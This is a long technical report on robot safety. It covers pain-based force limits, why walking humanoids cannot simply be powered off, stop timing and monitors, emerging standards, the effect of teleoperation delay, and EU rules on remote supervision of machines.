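The two teams' results differ partly because Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place and used a smaller contact surface. With their chest limit, the 10 kg robot in the example could move at only 0.25 m/s instead of 0.63 m/s.

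Even at these lower limits, about three quarters of people would feel slight pain, because both teams followed the standard's practice of setting the limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds.

Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that it takes about three times as much force to cause bruising or swelling as to cause pain. For the chest, the threshold for bruising or swelling would be around 330 N, so a blow at the standard's limit of 280 N would probably hurt but might not leave a bruise. The margin is uncertain because researchers have not fully explained how the two thresholds are related.

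The Mainz pressure limits are also in dispute. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, repeated the test on a small control group with the same type of device and found lower pressures on most parts of the body, such as 70 N/cm² on the breastbone instead of 120. They concluded that the Mainz figures did not represent people's pain thresholds. The Mainz figures also imply that a knock to the abdomen hurts at about a third of the pressure of a slow squeeze, although people generally tolerate brief loads better.

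Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed metal blocks of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. The middle size, 14 mm across, needed the most force to cause pain at all six places, although one would expect the largest to need the most. Just above the elbow, it took an average of 64 N, compared with 20 N for the smaller block and 32 N for the larger one. The Mainz study used the 14 mm block, so force limits based on that study could be too high for other shapes. The 2026 experiment needs repeating because it had so few subjects and used a hand-cranked device.

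According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 nevertheless adopted the limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees have the newer results for the next revision.

### The cost in speed and payload

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the limits would slow a Franka Emika arm with no tool or load. The arm could average more than 1.5 m/s near most of the body if the controller could identify which part of the body the arm might hit, rule out clamping and calculate the arm's effective mass in each posture. Without that information, the designer has to assume the worst case, a clamped face, and the limit falls to 0.10 m/s, so a one-metre movement would take ten seconds.

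A payload lowers the speed limit further. An arm whose moving parts weigh 20 kg has an effective mass of 10 kg when empty and 20 kg when it carries a 10 kg box. The box lowers the arm's speed limit from 0.63 to 0.48 m/s for a free impact on the chest, and from 0.28 to 0.20 m/s for a clamped chest.

Designers can recover some of this speed. Padding acts as a second spring, so a layer as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed by about 40%, as long as it did not compress fully. Extra freedom of movement can also make contact less dangerous, because an arm with a spare joint can take a posture that puts less of its mass behind a likely blow. Some controllers limit contact force only when a person is close and let the arm move faster the rest of the time.

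None of this helps much with a heavy mobile robot. The speed limit for hitting the chest of a person who is free to move levels off at 0.28 m/s as the robot gets heavier, because the person's mass then determines the force. But a 1,000 kg robot moving at about that speed has about 41 joules of kinetic energy, and the chest absorbs only 1.6 joules of that in the first impact. The robot keeps moving and may push the person over or against a wall. If it clamps them, the limit is 0.03 m/s, which is too slow for useful transport.

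Making a robot lighter helps little if it has to carry heavy loads. A humanoid can also fall, and gravity then determines its speed. A 1,000 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has to stop before it reaches anyone, so it still needs the full protective distance.

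## Why can a walking robot not simply be switched off?

A robot on two legs falls over when its power is cut, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. An arm bolted to the floor or a cart on four wheels stays upright without power.

A walking robot can fall when it is switched off, and the fall can do more harm than the movement someone wanted to stop. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) compiles data on more than 160 humanoid models for a study group of IEEE, an association of engineers. The average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass is 80 cm above the floor, a fall releases about 520 joules, roughly 13 times the energy of a 1,000 kg mobile robot moving at 0.28 m/s. A robot that toppled stiffly from a five-degree lean would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head would land at nearly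 7 m/s. A limp robot would fold at the knees and land more softly, but it could still trap someone underneath.

### How a walking robot keeps its balance

A motionless object stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by its points of contact. For a standing humanoid, this area covers both feet and the gap between them. While one leg swings forward, the area shrinks to the sole of the other foot.

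A walking robot also has to get rid of its momentum. The simplest model treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height on weightless legs. In this model, the robot can come to rest only if it has a foot on a spot called the capture point, which lies ahead of the centre of mass by:

capture distance = v × √(h ÷ g)

Here v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the centre of mass is 70 cm high, the capture point is 7 cm ahead at 0.25 m/s, 13 cm ahead at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm ahead at 1 m/s. A robot whose toes are 12 cm ahead of its centre of mass can therefore stop without taking another step at up to about 0.45 m/s. Above that speed it has to take at least one more step, and its legs need power until the step is complete.

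Brakes in the joints would not solve the problem, because they would lock the robot in whatever posture it had at that moment, perhaps on one foot and still moving forward. Prather and Keller write that designers must generally assume that such a pose is unstable, even though locked joints without power are a conventional safe state for a robot arm.

### Fail-passive machines and active safe states

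A machine is fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. Ding and colleagues point out that the main machine safety standards assume machines are fail-passive, and they call the mismatch between this assumption and walking robots the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is usually balanced standing. This is an active safe state because it lasts only while power and control continue.

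A standing humanoid can still fall after it has stopped if its battery runs out, a sensor fails, its software crashes or somebody bumps into it too hard, whereas a robot arm that has stopped and locked its brakes stays put through a power cut or a computer crash. A worker who sees the humanoid standing still might reasonably walk up to it, and would then be close enough to be hit if it fell.

The stop itself can also be dangerous. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards contain the rule "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A walking robot may have to step forward or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller conclude that designers of balancing robots cannot eliminate the hazards of instability and can only reduce the risk.

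### Stopping in mid-step and braking too hard

A humanoid's stopping time depends on when in its step the command arrives. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the floor, because its support polygon is large. If one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. An emergency can happen at any point in the step, so Ding and colleagues say the designer has to calculate the protective distance from the longer, mid-step stopping time.

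A walking robot also cannot brake as hard as an arm. The floor pushes back on its feet while its upper body keeps going, and if the push is too strong the robot tips over its toes. In the same simple model, the highest braking rate is:

a = g × d ÷ h

where d is how far the toes are ahead of the centre of mass. With toes 12 cm ahead and a centre of mass 70 cm high, the limit is 1.7 m/s², about half the braking rate of the arm in the earlier worked example. Putting a foot down 30 cm ahead raises it to 4.2 m/s², which is another reason why a fast walker has to take a step to stop.

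A load in front of the body lowers the limit. If a 66 kg robot holds a 16 kg box 40 cm in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 8 cm. Unless the robot leans back, that leaves 4 cm of the original 12.

In simulations in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, raising the friction between the robot and the floor increased the share of moments when a stop would fail from about 30% to 37%. The feet no longer slipped slightly as the robot braked hard, so it tripped over their edges.

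### Twelve lost connections

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues reported how a real humanoid, a Unitree G1 a little over 1.2 m tall, stopped in the Siemens cell. When someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the cell's safety controller sends the robot a wireless message. Software on the robot then commands its walking program to stop the robot and keep it standing. The motors stay powered throughout, and the robot may not move again until an operator has cleared the problem and confirmed this on a screen.

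The system also has a watchdog timer in case the connection fails. The team tested it by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

The 12 successful stops are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate well how often it fails. A robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still have about a 7% chance of making 12 in a row without falling. The trials also covered only one robot doing one light task.

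### How far away the person has to be

The slowest stop in the Siemens timing budget takes about 1.1 seconds. The table groups the timings by whether engineers can assess each part of the chain with established safety methods.

| Part of the response | Longest time | Can engineers assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the person and running the safety program | 61 ms | Yes |
| Sending the wireless message | 39 ms | Yes |
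| Receiving the message on the robot | 20 ms | No |
| Coming to a balanced standstill | 1,000 ms | No |

In the distance formula S = K × T + C, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 m in that time. If the curtain reliably detects objects of 30 mm, C adds 0.13 m. If the robot is walking toward the curtain at 0.5 m/s, its movement adds as much as 0.55 m, for a total of about 2.4 m. Before margins such as C, the humanoid needs 2.3 m, while the arm in the earlier example needed only 0.49 m at the same speed.

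The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m, so the curtain might have to stand well outside it, or the robot might have to stay near the far end, depending on which side is open.

The 1.1 seconds may also be too low for a worst case, because it includes only the 39 ms that the wireless message normally takes. If the connection is lost, the watchdog can take up to 192 ms to react. The slowest stop would then take about 1.27 seconds, close to the longest of the 12 trials, and the person would cover 2.0 m in that time.

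Neither distance allows for a fall after the stop. To keep people clear of a toppling G1 as well, a designer would have to add roughly the robot's height, bringing the total to more than 3.6 m.

### The part that nobody can certify yet

Ding and colleagues compare their cell with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine to show where certification fails. Both have three parts: one detects the danger, one decides to stop and one carries out the stop. In the reference design, the last part consists of two switches that cut the power. Engineers know how often such switches fail, so they can calculate that this part fails dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. The three parts together fail dangerously about 7 times per billion hours, which meets performance level e, the highest grade.

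In the humanoid cell, the robot's receiver and balancing program replace the two switches. Nobody has established how often the receiver and program fail dangerously or what share of their faults the system would detect. The balancing program is the manufacturer's own and runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Siemens put a software version of an industrial controller on the same computer, which gives the stop command a standard way to enter the computer but does not make the robot's response any more reliable.

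This uncertified part accounts for about nine tenths of the stopping time. Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that the sensors and safety controller, not the complete system, could reach level e. They leave out a second protection, a laser-based obstacle stop on the robot, because its reliability is also unknown.

Even the stop category is uncertain. They suggest that the halt most resembles category 1, in which power goes off once the machine is still. But their robot needs power to stay standing, which fits category 2 better. They write that to classify the stop definitively, someone would have to test how the robot stops and whether it ever cuts its power.

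Ding and colleagues have yet to do much of the testing they planned. The plan lists eight situations, with 20 to 30 trials of each where possible. In some, a person interrupts the curtain while the robot is walking, picking up an object or putting one down. Others test emergency stops during walking and handling. The paper gives outcomes only for the lost connections. A later study is to cover the stopping distance at different speeds, the number of needless stops, the effect of lost data packets and the reliability of repeated restarts. The mechanical stop times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds come from video, but Ding and colleagues do not report how many stops they filmed or how fast the robot was walking.

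### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

It would help to know beforehand when a stop might fail. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens built a monitor that continuously estimates whether a humanoid robot could stop safely if somebody pressed the stop button at that moment. They described it in March 2026 in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*.

The answer depends on the fallback controller, the program that takes over on a stop command. Here it brings the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the floor and its arms in a default position. For each state x, meaning the robot's posture, movement and position, the researchers define:

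V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches this posture within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit on the way

A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a threshold α. Whether a state is safely stoppable can depend on the fallback controller, so a better controller would enlarge the set of such states.

Measuring V(x) on a real robot would mean making it fall many times, so the team instead recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor, carrying it elsewhere and putting it down. The robot worked in an empty space while an augmented-reality headset displayed a virtual conveyor, so there was no real one to hit. The team copied moments from these recordings into a simulator, started the fallback controller from each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. They then trained a neural network to predict the result from the robot's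 state.

A robot can stop easily from most moments in a run, and these moments add little to the network's training. The team therefore started with three runs and, in each new batch, sampled more densely the kinds of states that the network had misclassified. After 54 simulated runs, the network, trained on 7,339 examples, recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. Evenly spaced sampling needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2%.

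Most of the failures were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed in place, but its upper body hit something as the arms returned to their default position. The fallback controller has no information about the surroundings, so it moves the arms the same way whether or not a conveyor is there. The estimated risk therefore rose when the robot picked up or put down the object, and stayed low while it walked. For this task, a fallback controller that kept the arms still near the conveyor might prevent more failed stops than a better monitor would.

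*Knowing Their Limits*, a September 2026 news article from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, gives other cases in which standing is itself risky. People may surround the robot, the floor may be slippery or uneven, or the robot may be holding something.

### How accurate is the monitor?

The team tested the monitor on five new runs of the real robot. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The table compares this result with simulations in which the researchers varied the threshold.

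| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strict threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, middle threshold | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, lenient threshold | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Five runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

With the middle threshold, the monitor caught the same share of unsafe states in simulation and on the real robot, but it raised far more false alarms on the real one. If about 35% of the states were unsafe, as in the training data, more than a third of its alarms would be false, and about one in 23 of the states it classified as safe would be unsafe.

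Even these percentages probably measure how well the monitor agrees with a simulator, not how often a real robot survives a stop. The team labelled its recordings by simulating a stop from each recorded state, and seems to have done the same for the five test runs. If the simulator is wrong about how the G1 brakes on a real factory floor, the monitor will be wrong in the same way.

The researchers propose having the monitor trigger the fallback controller itself when the estimated chance of success drops below the threshold. But the fallback controller is likely to fail when the estimate is low, so the warning has to come while the chance is still fairly high. They also suggest a second controller that would first bring the robot back to a state from which it can be stopped, but a person in the robot's way may not have time for this extra step. According to the Carnegie Mellon University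 Robotics Institute, the monitor currently alerts a human operator, who can stop the robot or move it somewhere less risky.

### Does 99% accuracy meet safety integrity level 2?

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are grades of reliability for protective systems, similar to performance levels. The paper argues that a monitor that recognises more than 99% of unsafe states fundamentally achieves the risk reduction that SIL 2 requires.

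IEC 61508, the general standard behind safety integrity levels (SILs), has two scales. For a protective function needed at most once a year, SIL 2 means failing fewer than once in every 100 times it is needed. But a robot that picks things up all day enters hard-to-stop states many times an hour. For functions used this often, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

If the robot entered unsafe states ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, as it did with the strict threshold, it would miss one about every 16 hours. Comparing this rate with SIL 2 is rough, because the monitor checks each risky movement many times and a miss does harm only if someone needs to stop the robot at that moment. Those two factors would have to reduce the rate about 60,000-fold to reach SIL 2, and the paper provides no evidence that they do. The 99% figure also comes from simulation,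 and the figure for the real robot is 94.1%.

A safety level also takes account of broken sensors, computer faults and mistakes in development, none of which the accuracy figure includes. Five months later, Ding and colleagues wrote that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but gives probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee. Ding and two of the three co-authors had also worked on the monitor.

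Prather and Keller suggest that safety integrity levels (SILs) may be a poor fit for walking robots. SILs use a failure rate per hour, which suits parts that wear out or break at random. But a robot can lose its balance with every part working if its program can't handle a particular floor or push. They think success rates under stated conditions describe this better, and point to the car industry, which has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without a fault. It therefore makes sense to measure a robot's probability of stopping safely, but no standard yet converts that probability into a SIL.

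### How Digit's stopping systems developed

The history of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, shows how these problems arise in practice. Much of this account comes from the company itself. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the only functional safety device on early versions, up to the third generation, was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this introduced a new risk because the robot fell when it lost contact with the controller. The 12 Siemens trials tested for this kind of failure.

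The company next moved the safety controller onto the robot, where it could intervene if the main software failed. It also added a control pendant for staff and a category 1 stop, which lets the robot come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the safety controller supports functions at performance level d. That grade does not measure how reliably the robot keeps its balance while stopping.

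Agility did not think these measures were enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers. These barriers take up a lot of floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer says nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure of 10 by 20, presumably in feet. Those enclosures would cover about 2,800 m².

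Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. The company says the robot detects people with sensors and AI, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, adds that a person will be able to stop it with a pendant from another company, FORT Robotics, and that deliveries will begin in 2027.

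Sitting down is a sensible response to the fail-passive gap, because a robot sitting firmly on the floor doesn't depend on its balancing program and can lose power without falling far. But the robot has to balance on the way down, and sitting probably takes longer than stopping. It may therefore work better when a person approaches from several metres away than when someone steps out from behind a shelf. None of these accounts gives a stopping time, a stopping distance or a figure for how often the robot fails to detect someone.

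Before launching Digit 5, Agility said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that it had solved the problem of working safely near people. None of the accounts of Digit 5 names an outside body that has certified it for this use. Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a technology vendor's blog post, mentions that Agility reported passing a field safety inspection at one working site. Passing at one site is little evidence that a new model will be safe without barriers. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

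### The standard for balancing robots

An outside body would also have trouble deciding what to test Digit 5 against. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industry. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1, and it covers only the risk that a load will tip the robot over because it is too heavy or too far out.

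ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict public access, and it excludes robots that a person steers continuously. A second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, will follow.

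By mid-2026, the standard was a committee draft and the committee had begun its consultation. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. A wider round of comments and voting still has to follow, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. Until the standard is published, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot is safe enough.

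The drafters have few agreed tests to build on. In September 2025, Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids and none for checking whether a robot's balance function protects people well enough. They propose tests in which someone pushes a standing robot, loads it unevenly or makes it fall on purpose. In *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, Jin (2026) has since reported a first international test standard for walking robots, covering stairs, slopes and obstacles. This standard fills part of the gap, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still not stop safely beside a person.

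Prather and Keller also describe how a humanoid could keep its distance from people. The robot would have a zone around it with a radius equal to its own height, extended in the direction it is moving. If a person entered the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the floor and adopt a posture from which it would fall away from them. They offer this only as an example, and the Siemens timings suggest that the zone would be too small. For a robot of average height, the radius is 1.63 m. A person walks that far in about a second, so they could reach the robot just as it comes to rest. The report also suggests soft contact points, airbags and, in hazardous areas, overhead frames that could hold a falling robot.

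China has moved faster with a different kind of standard. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily article based on an interview with one of the drafters. Most of the requirements it describes concern performance. For example, a humanoid should be able to walk steadily at 1 m/s or more without a load and update its information about its own posture at least 200 times a second. But the standards also suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people.

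At least in the simple model above, a robot moving at that speed can almost stop without taking another step, so the limit should make falls less likely. It has less effect on the distance that people need. With the Siemens stopping time, the person's walking accounts for about three quarters of the 2.3 m. Halving the robot's speed to 0.25 m/s would shorten the distance by less than 30 cm if the stopping time stayed the same, whereas halving the stopping time would shorten it by more than a metre.

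## Can a person redirect a robot instead of stopping it?

A stop command can leave a robot in a dangerous position. An arm may halt with an engine block hanging over a mechanic, or a cart may block the only doorway out of a burning storeroom. If an arm stops while pouring molten metal, the unfinished process can cause an accident. An arm that has pinned someone against a table needs to back away to free them, and a walking robot may need another step before it can stand still.

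The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to trigger certain "safeguard movements" where necessary, or to let someone trigger them. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Losing power or a network connection must not make a machine drop what it is holding.

The main alternatives to a stop each have their own risks:

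| Response | What the robot does | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Keeps to its path at a lower speed | Nobody is sure yet whether the movement is wrong | The robot still arrives |
| Retreat | Backs away, usually the way it came | It is pressing on someone | Somebody else may now be behind it |
| Release | Opens its gripper or lets its joints go slack | A person has to pull free | The load falls or the arm sags |
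| Follow a new path | Takes another route to its goal | Something blocks the way | The new route may have people on it too |
| Hand over | Gives control to a person | The program has no suitable response | The person may not understand the situation yet |

### Hand guiding, speed dials and pendants

In hand guiding, a person takes hold of the robot, usually by a handle near the tool, and pushes it where it should go. The controller measures the push and moves the arm in the same direction, often at a speed proportional to the force. If the arm moves at 1 cm/s for every newton, a push of 20 N moves it at 20 cm/s.

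Hand guiding takes little training because the arm goes where the person pushes. This avoids the confusion between left and right that OSHA describes. But the person must be within the robot's reach, and the robot must be moving slowly enough to grab. Pushing an arm that is still running its program may only trigger its collision detection. Hand guiding is therefore most useful after a stop, for example to move an arm off a trapped colleague.

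A speed override is a dial or slider that scales the programmed speed without changing the path. Suppose an arm one metre away approaches at 1 m/s, and somebody uses the override to cut its speed to a quarter. If the arm slows at 3.33 m/s², as in the earlier example, it takes 3.7 seconds to arrive instead of one. The person doesn't need to know where the arm is heading, and a needless slowdown does little harm. However, reaching for the dial can take a full second, and by then the arm would already have arrived. The dial is also generally an ordinary control, not a safety function, so nobody should rely on it to keep the arm slow.

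With a pendant, an operator can move the arm one joint at a time while holding the enabling switch. A six-joint arm offers 12 choices, two directions for each joint. Under Hick's law, a long-established result in psychology, each doubling of the number of equally likely choices adds very roughly 0.15 seconds to decision time. Choosing among 12 movements would therefore take about half a second longer than responding when only one movement is possible.

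By the same formula, a seventh joint would add only about 0.03 seconds. Mistakes are probably a bigger problem than the extra time, because the operator has to work out which joint will move the arm away from the person, and that depends on the arm's posture.

### Driving a whole robot from a distance

A remote driver watches the robot through cameras and steers it over a network. The layout of the controls matters more when the robot has more parts. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, compares three layouts for a robot with two arms, a waist, a head and a mobile base. The operator had to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot, 30 times with each layout.

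The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers operated every part. It fell to 26.7 seconds when software coordinated the waist, and to 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the base and head. The robot's freedom of movement therefore added much less time when the operator could move several parts at once.

The operator's skill also matters. Six operators using ordinary screens took five to seven weeks to raise their output to between two and four and a half times its initial level. Someone who takes over only in emergencies would get far less practice. The tasks were planned, and the team did not measure how quickly an operator can steer a robot away from a person.

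### How delay turns into distance

The video takes time to reach the driver, and the command takes time to reach the robot. If the two delays add up to τ, a robot moving at speed v travels v × τ before a correction arrives, even if the driver reacts instantly.

| Total delay | At 0.25 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.3 s | 7.5 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |
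| 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |

The driver's reaction time adds to the delay. With the 0.53-second average from Sugimoto's experiment and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel about 1.7 m.

Delay also makes steering less stable, because the driver keeps correcting an error that has already gone. In a simple model, the driver moves the robot back toward its path at a speed of k × x, where x is the error on the screen. Here τ also includes the driver's own reaction time. The model gives two limits:

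- The robot returns to its path without overshooting if k is at most 1 ÷ (e × τ), or about 0.37 ÷ τ.
- It swings from side to side by growing amounts if k is more than π ÷ (2τ), or about 1.57 ÷ τ.

If the error is 10 cm and the delay τ is 0.3 seconds, the driver can correct it at up to 12 cm/s without overshooting. If the driver corrects faster than 52 cm/s, each swing is larger than the last. Doubling the delay halves both limits, so drivers have to correct more gently even though the robot travels further between corrections.

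In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both effects first became significant between 200 and 300 ms. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms.

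Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, because speed and the brain signals changed little at longer delays. This limit seems too long for a robot near people. The drivers were already slower and less accurate by 400 ms, and the levelling off may only mean that they could not compensate any further.

An automatic driver's performance dropped more abruptly as delay increased. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a program used delayed video to keep a simulated vehicle in its lane. Over 180 runs, the vehicle stayed in its lane reliably with video delays below 150 ms, but it rarely finished the course once the delay passed about 225 ms. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner. The stability model predicts this kind of sudden drop, although people may be able to avoid it by slowing down.

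Maniformer recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 ms and finds little benefit in reducing it further. Besides network delay, the total includes lag from any filter that smooths the operator's movements. Such a filter may take less than a millisecond to run but still make the robot lag by more than 200 ms, because it relies on past positions. At 2 m/s, a 200 ms lag puts the robot 40 cm behind the operator.

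### Moving and waiting

With longer delays, people stop steering continuously. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described this in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), which tested delays of about one to three seconds, similar to those between the Earth and the Moon. Their subjects made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one. The total time is roughly:

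total time = M + N × (τ + r)

where M is the time spent moving, N the number of separate movements and r the person's reaction time. Suppose a task needs five movements that take 10 seconds altogether, and r is 0.2 seconds. It takes 16 seconds with a one-second delay and 26 seconds with a three-second delay.

Moving and then waiting avoids the growing swings, because the driver never corrects a movement that is still under way. But it works only if nothing else moves during the wait. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 m in three seconds, so they could enter the robot's path before the driver sees them. The driver also can't use this method to redirect a robot that is already approaching someone, because the first correction still arrives too late.

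*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes a milder form of the same behaviour. When the video lags, operators notice an overshoot only after it has happened, pause for the picture to catch up, and then correct the movement.

### Setting goals and handling exceptions

Supervisory control, a term Sheridan helped establish, avoids much of the delay problem by leaving fast corrections to the robot. A person sets a goal, such as moving ten crates to a loading bay, and the robot steers itself. The person monitors its progress and intervenes only in exceptional cases. Some learned controllers accept such goals as spoken or written instructions.

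The disadvantage is that the supervisor may know little about the situation when an exception occurs. Most measurements of how long people need to catch up come from research on automated cars. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes for 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Placements improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

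A person can need even longer to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from the automation when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

A warehouse aisle is simpler than a motorway, and robots are slower than cars, but a remote supervisor may first have to find out which robot needs help and open the right camera view. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 7 to 12 m in 7 to 12 seconds. A supervisor can therefore help a robot that has already stopped or has plenty of room, but usually not one that is about to hit someone.

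Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* similarly argues that a person assigned to supervise a robot offers little protection if they can't intervene in practice. It lists slowing, stopping, asking for human help and switching to a simpler controller as possible safe responses. Asking for help is probably safest when combined with one of the others, so that the robot isn't still moving at full speed while the supervisor assesses the situation.

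### One supervisor for several robots

Supervisory control also lets one person look after several robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, estimate the largest number from two times:

number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to help it. If a robot can work alone for four minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person could in theory manage nine such robots.

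With nine robots, however, the supervisor would have no spare time. If the robots need help at random and independently, there is about a 61% chance that when one needs help, at least one of the other eight already does. With four robots, the chance is about 30%. The formula is therefore more useful for planning routine work than for deciding how many robots a person can keep safe.

In *Scaling Effects in Multi-Robot Control*, Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) tested people who directed 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots in a search for disaster victims. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots but worsened from 8 to 12, and workload rose with each increase. The experiment measured how well people searched, so the number of robots one person can safely direct without collisions could be quite different.

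Agility's plans for fleets of its Digit 5 humanoid rely partly on a person with a stop pendant. Koetsier reports that the company and its partner FORT Robotics also intend to give the robots safety information from beyond their own sensors. This could mean that fewer exceptions need a person, but Koetsier gives no figures.

### What EU law allows a remote supervisor to do

Under the Machinery Regulation, a driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may steer it by remote control. A supervisor oversees an autonomous mobile machine from a distance, without having to watch it all the time, and may only start it, stop it or send it to safety. Someone who steered a robot around a pallet to finish a delivery would therefore seem to be acting as its driver.

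The European Union also requires the following of the supervisory function:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangers that require intervention.
- The supervisor may give orders only while the machine's protective devices are working.
- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

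The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions even while it carries out the supervisor's orders. The machine must also work in a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. The law therefore does not make safety depend on the supervisor reacting in time, which fits the evidence on how long people need to understand a situation before they can act.

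Under a separate rule, remotely driven machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition in effect requires a watchdog timer.

The section on supervision sets no limit on delay or on the number of machines per supervisor. But the regulation's ergonomics rules direct designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. That is hard to reconcile with having a supervisor watch many screens for a whole shift.

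### Changes to the regulation in 2026

IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists an early correction and two later amendments. The correction moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. The first amendment, from 2024, concerns emergency procedures in a crisis, and the second, published on 24 July 2026, concerns AI. Neither amendment changes the supervisory function or the starting date.

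Under the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that shows why.

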